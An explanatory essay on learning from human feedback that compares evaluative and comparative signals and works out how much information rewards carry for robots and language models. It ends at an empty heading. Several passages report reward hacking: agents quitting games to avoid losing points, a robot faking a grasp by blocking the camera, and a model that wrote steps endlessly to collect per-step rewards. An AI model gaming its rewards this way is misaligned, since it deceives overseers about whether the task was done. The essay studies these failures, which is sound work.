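# Can rewards and comparisons from people teach a learning agent rules, concepts and reasons?

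## The question and the kinds of feedback involved

In learning from human feedback, people judge what an artificial agent does, and an algorithm adjusts the agent until its behaviour earns better judgments. An agent is any program, such as a robot controller or a game player, that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. Its policy is its mapping from situations to actions. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. The teacher is the person who judges the agent's behaviour, or a program that stands in for that person.

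The approach addresses a difficulty in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to write the reward function, the formula that assigns a number to each step. This is easy for a game with a score but hard for a robot that works in somebody's kitchen, and formulas that look sensible often reward the wrong behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

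People who can't write a formula for good behaviour can often still tell it from bad. But the agent receives only a key press for "good", or a click on the better of two video clips. The teacher may have had in mind a rule, a concept, or a reason for disliking what the agent did, and the feedback contains none of these. In 1950, Alan Turing doubted that rewards and punishments alone could teach a machine. Other researchers point to agents that seem to have learned what the teacher meant anyway. To decide who is right, we need to be clear about what the feedback consists of and what would count as learning a rule, concept or reason.

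### Scoring one piece of behaviour

Evaluative feedback, also called scalar feedback, is a single good/bad signal or number that the teacher gives to one piece of behaviour. TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") is an early and influential system that uses it. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) tested TAMER on two simple games.

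A TAMER agent does not treat the teacher's key presses as reward to collect over time. It builds a model of the teacher. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. If the teacher then presses the positive or the negative key, the agent compares that signal with what its model predicted and corrects the model a little. If the teacher presses nothing, the model stays as it is, since the teacher may have looked away or may be satisfied. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write the procedure as two equations, which amount to this:

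$$E(\hat{H}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(h_i - \hat{H}(s_i,a_i)\bigr)^2, \qquad a_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s_{\text{next}},a)$$

The teacher has given $n$ signals so far, where $h_i$ is the signal for taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $\hat{H}$ is the agent's model for predicting these signals. The left-hand equation adds up the squared errors of the predictions, and the agent looks for the model that minimizes this total, $E$. The agent then uses the right-hand equation to choose the action that the model rates highest in the next state. It never plans ahead. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive teacher has already considered a move's long-term effects before pressing the key, so the signal reflects them.

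Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb out. In each game at least a quarter of the trainers could not program, and none of them knew how the agent learned. In Mountain Car the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the algorithm spread the feedback from each key press across the agent's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. The Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game, when the self-taught programs in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared five or fewer. But the human-trained agents levelled off far below the best of those programs, which eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after thousands of games. Most human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the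 fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent any further.

In the Tetris set-up, the designers gave the agent a fixed list of board features and the teacher's key presses only set the weight of each one, so the teacher never had to convey what a feature was. *Deep TAMER* (2017) moved the method to an Atari bowling game, where, according to Zhang and colleagues, the agent worked from screen images that a separately trained network had first compressed. Nine people trained agents, and after fifteen minutes every agent matched or beat its own trainer's average score, so people can evidently teach a skill they don't have.

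Teachers' key presses vary more than the equations imply. Some teachers mostly reward and some mostly punish, and a teacher may stop praising a good move once the agent makes it every time. Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the researchers changed what a trainer's silence meant by changing the instructions. The designer has to decide how to interpret even a one-key signal before an agent can learn from it.

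### Choosing between two clips

Comparative feedback, usually called a preference, is a statement of which of two or more behaviours is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work with deep neural networks, and most later work on preferences starts from their design. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more reward. The reward comes from a reward model, a function trained on the teacher's judgments to score new behaviour.
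2. The system cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, out of what the agent did and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, or declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system throws the pair away.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the choices so far.

The link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

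$$\hat{P}\left[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2\right] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Each clip is a sequence of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, where $t$ counts the steps and the superscript marks the clip. $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score for one step, and the sum is the clip's total score. The exponential function $\exp$ makes every term positive, so that the fraction is a probability. $\hat{P}$ is the predicted probability that the person picks clip 1. It depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give one half, and a one-point lead for clip 1 gives about 73 per cent. Elo ratings in chess use the same logic. Fitting the model means finding the $\hat{r}$ that makes people's actual choices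 as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also included a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. To save the teacher's time, the system trained several reward models at once and prioritized pairs on which they disagreed, although in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

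Each task took contractors only 30 minutes to 5 hours. They compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, spending three to five seconds on an average query. The robot simulations used 700 human judgments each and the Atari games 5,500. On most tasks, agents trained on these judgments did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, agents trained with a program that answered the same queries by looking up the built-in reward.

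The exceptions are more informative. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the agent learned clearly better from human choices than from that program's answers, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes anyone, so it learns little from the score. Human judges favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices outperformed one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. In Qbert, by contrast, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because one or two seconds of the game are hard to make sense of.

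In the result people remember best, researchers used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of the work, reports that writing a reward function for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. The agent also needed about 70 hours of simulated practice, so the comparisons were far from its only source of information.

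All this is a starting point, not the current state of the art. Learning from comparisons goes back to at least 2011, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, and the 2017 paper's contribution was scale. For the robot tasks, its reward model was a two-layer network with 64 units per layer that started with no prior knowledge. Comparisons later became the usual human feedback for tuning language models, so much so that many people take "human feedback" to mean only pairwise preferences, as *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) observes. Unlike the 2017 network, a language model already has a great deal of knowledge when it starts learning from comparisons.

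### What the teacher knows and what the teacher can say

The contractors who trained the Ant robot had a short written rule for comparing robots. Standing upright mattered most, then having the body's centre as high as possible, and speed to the right broke ties between robots that were both upright or both down. The contractors could convey this rule to the agent only through hundreds of separate choices, each made by pressing an arrow key for left, right, tie or can't tell.

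Explicit knowledge is the kind people can state in words or symbols. Tacit knowledge is the kind they show in their judgments but cannot fully state, such as how to recognise a face. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the notion of tacit knowledge famous. In Communications of the ACM in 2021, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described the history of AI as a move from tasks for which people have explicit knowledge to tasks for which they have only tacit knowledge, made possible by having enough labelled data to learn from.

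For tacit knowledge, a judgment may be the best a teacher can offer. Knox and Stone defend their key presses on this ground, since a trainer sometimes knows that the agent did badly but can't say why, which makes advice hard to give. The case for relying on judgments is weaker when the knowledge is explicit. In their position paper *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) grant that comparing clips could in theory convey both tacit and explicit preferences, but call it "wildly cumbersome" for the explicit ones. They propose that people and agents also communicate through named concepts.

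In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of human preference is explicit, using 317 million judgments, including votes, prizes and editors' decisions, of 2.8 million texts. They trained one model directly on the texts and judgments, and compared it with a model that saw only how each text scored on criteria written in words or as programs. The written criteria captured at least 85 per cent of preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61 and 85 per cent in peer review and creative writing. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the remainder other than tacit knowledge, but they do not claim that it is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Most real judgments are probably a mixture of the explicit and the tacit. The backflip was also a mixture, since OpenAI's staff were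 able to write it down, but not very well.

### A warehouse robot, and three tests

A small invented case makes it easier to say what a teacher might be trying to get across. A robot fetches goods in a warehouse, and its teacher wants it never to carry a liquid past the electronics shelf. The teacher watches short clips and either marks each one good or bad, or picks the better of two. Eight yes/no features describe every clip:

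- the load is a liquid
- the route passes the electronics shelf
- the container is blue
- the container has a lid
- the load is heavy
- the robot is moving fast
- a person is standing in the aisle
- the clip ends inside the storage area

A clip is bad exactly when both of the top two features are present, and the other six make no difference. The learner sees the eight answers and the teacher's judgment, but isn't told which features matter or how they combine. Its task is easier than a real robot's, because a robot would also have to work out from camera images what a liquid is.

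The teacher's rule is a general statement of which behaviour is acceptable in which cases, including new ones. A concept is a category that people can name and apply to new cases, such as "liquid". A reason is what a judgment is based on. The clip was bad because the load was a liquid and the shelf was close, and this matters because spills ruin electronics. A robot needs that further reason to adapt when the manager moves the electronics to another aisle. If it has learned only to keep liquids out of aisle four, it will keep doing so even when the aisle holds only towels.

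Nobody can look inside the robot and find the rule there, at least not easily, so the evidence has to come from behaviour. Three tests, in rising order of difficulty:

1. **Judged cases.** The agent behaves correctly in the situations the teacher judged.
2. **Rival rules.** The agent behaves correctly in new situations, chosen so that the intended rule and its rivals give different verdicts. Suppose every liquid in training came in a blue container. Then "no blue containers past the shelf" fits all the teacher's judgments, and it takes a clear bottle of water, or a blue box of screws, to find out which rule the robot follows.
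3. **Reuse.** The agent applies what it learned in a different task without fresh teaching. The same robot, now loading vans, keeps the paint away from the laptops.

A robot that had only memorised its clips would still pass on the cases people judged, so passing them is weak evidence that it learned anything more. Applying a lesson in new settings may be too strict a test for a rule, since people learn many house rules that they never apply elsewhere, but it is a fair test for a concept or a reason.

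Christiano and colleagues' agents did more than memorise, since people judged less than 1 per cent of their behaviour and they coped with the rest. But the researchers did not design situations to separate rival rules, and the results were mixed where such situations arose by accident. They trained one Enduro agent to keep level with other cars, and it mostly did, but changes in the background confused it. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera. From that viewpoint, the human judges gave the same feedback for grasping the object as for appearing to grasp it, and the researchers had to draw thick white lines into the scene so that the judges could estimate depth. These experiments offer no evidence about reuse, because the researchers collected a new set of comparisons for every task.

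## How much information a reward or a comparison can carry

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He had tried this on a small scale with a machine that became less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever came just before a reward. The machine learned a few things, but Turing thought his teaching too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He doubted teaching by rewards and punishments alone because the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

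Turing's example is "Casabianca", a forty-line poem that British schoolchildren used to learn by heart. If a child could discover the text only by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", Turing wrote that the child "would probably feel very sore indeed". Twenty yes/no answers can single out one item among about a million, but a poem contains much more information. English carries roughly one bit per letter for a reader who is good at guessing what comes next. The poem would therefore take something like a thousand questions even if the child asked perfect ones, and about half of them would bring a blow.

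Turing wanted to use rewards alongside "unemotional" channels. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and would then send orders through the unemotional channels. Turing sketched a machine with logical inference built in that accepts everything its teacher says as true. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine derives the order and starts its homework. A warehouse robot trained this way could learn about liquids and electronics from one sentence. Somebody would still have to teach it the language first, and Turing didn't estimate how many rewards that would take.

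### The most that one judgment can carry

Claude Shannon had founded information theory two years earlier, and his measure makes Turing's rough count exact. If a learner gives an answer probability $p$ beforehand, then receiving that answer is worth $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. An answer with an even chance is worth one bit, an answer with a chance of one in a hundred about 6.6 bits, and an answer the learner was certain of nothing at all. Since the learner can't know in advance whether it will get a yes or a no, what matters is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

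$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This average is the entropy of the answer. It is highest, at one bit, when $p$ is one half, and falls to zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) applies the formula to language models that make eight attempts at each problem. Four successes in eight give 1 bit per attempt, two give 0.81 and one gives 0.54. The paper's method steers training towards a pass rate of one half.

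The probability $p$ depends on what the learner already expects, so once an agent has become reliable, a teacher who keeps pressing "good" gives it almost no new information. Entropy is also only an upper limit on how much the learner can learn from a signal. If a teacher presses keys at random, the presses are very hard to predict but contain no information about what the teacher wants.

A teacher can convey more information per answer by choosing among more options. Picking the best of $K$ clips carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, and ranking all of them carries at most $\log_2 K!$, because $K$ clips can be ordered in $K!$ ways. For four clips, that is 2 bits for the choice and about 4.6 for the ranking. The ranking settles six pairwise comparisons but carries fewer than six bits, because some of the comparisons follow from the others. Sorting four clips can take five mental comparisons, so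 each comparison still yields about one bit, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that rankings burden the person more than a single yes/no judgment does. At one bit per pair, Christiano and colleagues' contractors could supply 12 to 20 bits a minute.

It may seem that a reward model gets round this limit, because it scores everything the agent does while people judge only a tiny part. But the reward model is a product of the teacher's judgments. Whatever the policy picks up about the teacher's intent has to pass through those judgments first, and a theorem called the data processing inequality applies to any such chain:

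$$I(\text{intent};\,\text{policy}) \;\le\; I(\text{intent};\,\text{judgments})$$

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. Processing $Y$ can lose some of these bits but can't add any. The reward model is trained on the teacher's past judgments, so its new scores add no information about the teacher's intent beyond what those judgments contained. The agent gains new information about that intent only when the teacher judges something new.

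In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why training a reward model first should help at all. They proved that under idealized conditions (perfect optimization, and the same set of functions available to the reward model and the policy) it leads to the same policy as training directly on the preferences. In practice, using a reward model usually works better. They tested several explanations on a summarization task, and the one that held up best is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A simple reward model is easier to learn from a limited set of preferences, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. On this account, the reward model helps the learner make better use of the information in the preferences.

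### Counting the warehouse rules

Suppose the learner in the warehouse example knows that the teacher's rule requires, forbids or ignores each of the eight features, and that a clip is bad when it meets all the conditions. The rule against liquids near the electronics requires two features and ignores the other six. Three options for each of eight features make $3^8 = 6{,}561$ candidate rules, so identifying one takes $\log_2 6{,}561 \approx 12.7$ bits. Even with a teacher who never makes a mistake, the learner needs at least 13 yes/no questions to be sure of finding the rule.

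Less convenient teaching raises the number quickly:

| Rules the learner considers | Teacher's answers | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,561 | always right, "good" and "bad" equally likely | 1 | 13 |
| 6,561 | as above, but 10% wrong | 0.53 | about 24 |
| 6,561 | always right, 1% "bad" | 0.08 | about 157 |
| 6,561 | forced choice between two random clips, 1% of clips bad | 0.02 | about 640 |
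| every possible rule | always right, "good" and "bad" equally likely | 1 | 256 |

When one answer in ten is wrong at random, each answer carries only $1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.53$ bits, so getting the 12.7 bits needed to identify one of 6,561 candidates takes about 12.7/0.53 ≈ 24 questions. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), this formula gives the average number of questions necessary and sufficient to find one item among very many when each question can depend on earlier answers. For only 6,561 candidates, it is an approximation.

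Rare violations reduce the information in an answer far more than mistakes by the teacher do. If the robot seldom takes a liquid near the electronics, and the teacher marks whatever the robot does, "bad" may come up once in a hundred clips. An average answer then carries 0.08 bits. Comparisons carry even less information about this rule, because two random clips are equally acceptable about 98 per cent of the time, and a teacher who has to pick one must then choose at random. A "tie" button is worth providing because it would remove these random choices.

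Even the figure of 13 is optimistic for a learner that can only show clips and ask whether they are bad. Any clip fits exactly 256 of the 6,561 rules, because for each of its eight features the rule must either ignore the feature or agree with the clip. So if all the rules are equally likely, the first clip has about a 4 per cent chance of being bad, and the first answer carries 0.24 bits on average, whichever clip the learner picks. After the first "bad", the learner can change one feature of that clip at a time and ask again. Each answer halves the number of remaining rules, so eight more questions identify the rule. The first "bad" supplies 4.7 bits, and these eight answers supply the other 8.

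Angluin's 1988 study *Queries and Concept Learning* calls this kind of question a membership query and compares it with richer kinds. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and a teacher who rejects it has to give an example on which it fails. The teacher's choice of example can carry several bits in addition to the "no". The choice can also carry information when the teacher picks the clips, because one well-chosen bad clip saves the robot a long search for its first bad clip.

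The last row of the table assumes nothing about the form of the rule. Eight yes/no features make 256 kinds of clip, and an arbitrary rule can treat each kind separately, so the learner needs 256 bits and a verdict on every kind. A verdict on one kind doesn't help the learner judge any other, so it can do well on the kinds the teacher judged but will do no better than chance on the rest.

With thirty features instead of eight, specifying a rule of the simple form takes about 48 bits, and specifying an arbitrary rule takes more than a billion. The 900 comparisons behind the backflip, if each were worth a full bit, could single out one rule among roughly $10^{270}$. That is more than enough if the learner considers only simple rules, but far too few if it considers every possible rule. Also, none of the 6,561 candidates contains a reason. A learner could identify the teacher's exact rule and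 still have no idea that spills ruin electronics, and more answers about clips would not help, because it could already predict them.

### Bits per episode in language models

In 2025 people debated how the same arithmetic applies to language models, which companies had begun to train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a solution, which counts as one episode, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of one or zero. The program replaces the teacher, and the "intent" is whatever the program accepts as correct.

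John Schulman made the best-known estimate of how much information rewards carry in *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts, and trains a small add-on called an adapter, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible, did as well as retraining the whole model. Schulman had expected this from counting bits. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt the model had at most 320,000 bits to absorb. A rank-1 adapter for the model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 3 million adjustable numbers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model, received at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million episodes, and Schulman predicted that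 a small adapter could hold those too.

The true totals must be lower, since one bit per attempt assumes that the model succeeds half the time. In the hardest case, an untrained model has to produce one correct token (a word or piece of a word) out of a vocabulary of 100,000. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, it sees the correct token and gains 16.6 bits. If it learns only whether its own guess was right, it gains about 0.0002 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. That verdict carries a full bit once the model is right half the time. But if every tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing, as the usual scaling laws suggest, a model that started from nothing would spend nearly all its training at success rates where verdicts carry almost no information. This is why reinforcement learning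 on right/wrong rewards needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and why designers try to keep the problems at the right level of difficulty.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared how much information a model can gain per unit of computing in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model can gain up to 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits later on. In reinforcement learning it gains at most one bit per episode, and an episode ran to more than 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models of the time and perhaps a million for long tasks at the frontier. Ord concluded that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less per unit of computing in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. He cautioned that these are upper limits,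 which models may not reach in either kind of training, and that a bit about whether a task succeeded is probably worth more than a bit about the wording of a stranger's comment on a discussion board.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) opens with the puzzle of how reinforcement learning produced such good results from so few bits. Much of the answer lies in what the model knows before the training starts. Ord guessed that the shortage of bits limits the breadth of what an agent learns more than the depth. He pointed to DeepMind's game-playing agents, which reached superhuman scores on single Atari games, although training on one game usually got in the way of learning another. That bears on whether an agent can reuse a lesson in a different task, but it is weak evidence that a shortage of bits causes narrow skills, because an agent that practises a single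 game will probably end up with a narrow skill however rich its feedback.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord later compared OpenAI's reasoning models and found that increasing the computing used in reinforcement learning 10,000-fold typically gave the same gain as increasing the computing used to answer 100-fold. The scarcity of information in rewards may be part of the cause, but the bit count alone doesn't predict that ratio, and other explanations could fit it as well.

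With a human teacher, attention can be the limit instead. In the backflip experiment, simulated practice was easy to produce, but the judge's attention was scarce. Long episodes also use up attention if somebody has to watch them to the end.

### Gradients, rare successes and intermediate rewards

A reward may be a single number, but the resulting update can change billions of weights at once, and some people asked whether so long a list of changes didn't amount to much more than a bit. In the simplest method of the kind these models use, known as policy gradient, the update is

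$$G = A\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the model's attempt, $\theta$ stands for its weights, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of that attempt. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make the attempt more probable. $A$, the advantage, is the reward minus the average reward of comparable attempts. The model could compute the gradient before anybody judged the attempt. Only $A$ depends on the judgment, and it sets how far the weights move and whether they move forwards or backwards along that direction. Thinking Machines uses the data processing inequality to prove that if $A$ can take $B$ distinguishable values, the update carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits about the reward function, however many weights the model has. The rest of the information in the update is about the attempt, which the model produced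 itself.

The entropy formula already accounts for a better objection, which is that some successes are more informative than others. If one attempt in a million succeeds, learning that an attempt succeeded provides about 20 bits, and it ought to change the model more than another success on an easy problem. But the other 999,999 attempts fail as expected and teach the model almost nothing, so the average is about 0.00002 bits per attempt. The warehouse learner is in the same position before its first bad clip. A person who supplied the rare success directly would change the calculation, because the learner would receive the 20 bits without having to go through the failures, but that person would be giving a demonstration rather than a reward.

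Some critics also pointed out that a designer can give rewards before the end of the episode. They are right, and the one-bit figure assumes a single final reward. A yes/no judgment on each of $T$ steps can carry up to $T$ bits. Thinking Machines concedes that the limit of one bit per episode may hold only for policy-gradient methods with a single final reward, and that an agent that also learns to predict its surroundings could learn more from every episode. Human teachers can also give richer feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues describe reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve of how well the agent is doing from moment to moment.

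A signal that can carry more information doesn't necessarily teach an agent more. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Similarly, a person's ratings of clips from one to ten carry less information than the scale allows if the person would give the same clip a six today and an eight tomorrow.

Mark Gernitis, a student at Stanford, ran a small test of denser rewards in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026). He trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics under three kinds of reward: one verdict on the final answer, a score from another model for each reasoning step, and a score for each token based on how a stronger model would have written it. If denser rewards put more information into the model, they should need bigger adapters, but an adapter of rank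 1 was enough in all three cases. Accuracy rose from about 38 per cent to 52 with the single verdict and to 43 with a score for every token. With a score for every step, it peaked at 48 and then collapsed to zero, because the model had learned to keep writing steps and never give an answer.

This is weak evidence, because each run had only 100 training steps and the test had only 100 problems. It also can't refute an upper limit, since a learner may always absorb less than the maximum. The collapse is more instructive. The model that scored the steps had no access to the correct answers and rated only whether each step looked plausible. Its scores provided many bits per episode about plausibility, but the designer wanted correct answers. A teacher who judges every movement of a robot runs a similar risk if those judgments follow a different standard from the final one.

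### Few bits and large changes in behaviour

These figures limit how much a learner can find out about what its teacher wants, but not how much its behaviour can change as a result. If a robot already has two complete ways of working, a single bit that selects between them can change everything it does for the rest of the day.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7.6 billion weights, and trained an adapter of just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. They trained it on school-level word problems, with a reward for each correct final answer, and accuracy on new problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent. The model went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass. Each attempt's reward carried at most one bit, so the rewards carried at most 90,000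 bits in total, and whatever the model retained from them had to fit into the adapter's 208 bits.

When the researchers trained the same 13 numbers on written solutions, accuracy reached only 83 per cent. They hypothesize that a written solution contains many more bits, most of them irrelevant to getting the answer right, and that the learner cannot tell which ones matter. With rewards, the features of an attempt that lead to success repeatedly coincide with high scores, while the effects of other features cancel out over many attempts.

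The 15-point gain may somewhat overstate the effect of training. In a separate set of results, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88 per cent on these problems, so part of the improvement probably depends on how the tester asks for the answer. But the effect also appears on harder material. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40 to 50 per cent, and training all the weights raised it to 55. Most of the mathematics must already have been in the frozen weights. Larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance, and Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems.

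## Why few bits can suffice when the learner already has the concept

Finding the warehouse rule took 12.7 bits because the learner held all 6,561 candidate rules equally probable. A robot built on a language model has been trained on plenty of text about spilled drinks and ruined laptops. Once it sees that a clip's features include "liquid" and "electronics shelf", it might instead give the teacher's rule a probability of one in eight before any feedback. Three well-chosen answers could then be enough. The main reply to Turing is that the teacher need not send the concept, only enough information to pick it out among the concepts the learner already has.

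### What a concept costs

The learner's prior $P(c)$ is how probable it holds concept $c$ before any feedback. The information needed to single out $c$ is

$$\text{cost}(c) = -\log_2 P(c)\ \text{bits}$$

This follows from Shannon's measure of the information in an answer. Suppose the teacher never makes a mistake, so that each candidate rule predicts every answer exactly. Before the learner receives the answers, their probability is the combined prior of all the rules that predict them. If $c$ is the only such rule, that probability is $P(c)$, so the answers together carry $\log_2(1/P(c))$ bits. A prior of 1/8 gives 3 bits and a prior of 1/6,561 gives 12.7.

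Getting three bits can take more than three judgments. If the robot shows random clips and only one in a hundred is bad, each answer gives about 0.08 bits, so even the well-prepared learner needs about 37 answers. Prior probabilities also add up to one, so a learner that gives some rules more probability must give others less. If this teacher were really worried about containers with lids, and the robot gave that rule a chance of one in a million, learning it would take 20 bits, more than a learner with no initial preference among the rules would need. If the prior is zero, the learner can never learn the rule, however many answers the teacher gives.

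Much of the reduction in bits comes from the names of the features. If the robot saw only eight unlabelled columns of yes and no, the number of bits needed would go back up to 12.7, although the teacher's judgments would be the same. With the names, the robot may also infer the teacher's reason without any further feedback, since it already knew that spills ruin electronics. But the judgments don't confirm that reason, because a teacher who bans liquids there to keep the floor from getting slippery would give the same ones. If that were the teacher's reason, the robot would draw the wrong conclusion when the manager moved the shelf.

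Nobody can simply read a neural network's prior for a concept out of its weights. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a related quantity that researchers can at least bound:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

$T$ is a task, $\delta$ a target score, and $P_\theta$ a program that can use a model with weights $\theta$. The quantity is the length in bits of the shortest such program that reaches $\delta$ on $T$. An efficient code describes a concept $c$ with prior probability $P(c)$ in about $-\log_2 P(c)$ bits, so a short program corresponds to a high prior.

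No algorithm can compute this minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues found upper limits on it by building programs out of compressed examples, small adapters or prompts and measuring their lengths. Programs of 151 kilobytes, or 1.2 million bits, were enough for strong performance on some of their tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. But models that had only been pretrained typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance, and no teacher could supply a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, by pressing keys. Further training to turn the models into assistants cut the length needed by several orders of magnitude. So a model can contain what a task requires and still need a lot of information to steer it towards the task.

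Small updates can also be used to calculate guarantees about performance on new problems, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does with tiny adapters like the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained. An adapter of 208 bits is too small to hold the answers to 7,500 training problems, so it can't have raised the score by storing them.

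### Many bits about everything, few bits about the task

One openly speculative explanation of why rewards work so well on language models fits these results. The many bits in pretraining cover everything from spelling to geography, and most of them are noise for any one task, while the single bit in a reward is about the task itself. On this account, the usual comparison of bits per unit of computing is correct but misleading, because it ignores how relevant the bits are to the task.

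On the same account, rewards can make small changes to a model very precisely, but they work only when the target is a few bits from the starting point. Learning English from nothing takes billions of bits, more than any realistic number of rewards could provide. This would explain why developers now often add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained on text that resembles the behaviour they want. It would also explain why older game-playing agents needed so much practice, since they had to learn from rewards how to interpret the screen as well as how to play.

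The weak point is the assumption that every bit of reward is about the task. This nearly holds when a program checks a sum, but a contractor who picks the better of two clips in four seconds may be responding to something other than the task.

### Raising and lowering the prior

If the starting point matters this much, changing it should change what the same rewards achieve. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, using a film line about life and a box of chocolates. They first trained some copies of several models to produce the line more often and others never to produce it. They then rewarded the models for producing the exact line.

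| Model | Produces the line before rewards | After rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, taught the line first | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B, unchanged | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained to avoid the line | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | 0.5% | 10% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unchanged | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The formula for the number of bits needed gives about 4.8 bits at 3.5 per cent and 7.7 at 0.5 per cent, which is a small difference. The results differ far more because the formula assumes a learner that can ask good questions, whereas a model in this kind of training can only make attempts and see which ones earn a reward. At 3.5 per cent it succeeds about once in 28 attempts, and at 0.5 per cent about once in 200. The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to $1/P$, while the number of bits grows only with its logarithm.

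A more detailed reward can overcome this. On one competition problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer 3.9 per cent of the time. Rewarding the final answer raised that to 10 per cent. When Clay and colleagues also gave partial credit for five intermediate results, it rose to 92 per cent, and the model produced solutions that differed from the reference one. So rewards can teach a model something it almost never did before. But the researchers took the five results from a known solution, so the reward contained a good part of what the model had to learn. A human teacher could do the same only if they already knew a solution and marked every stage of it.

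### Rewards that contain no information

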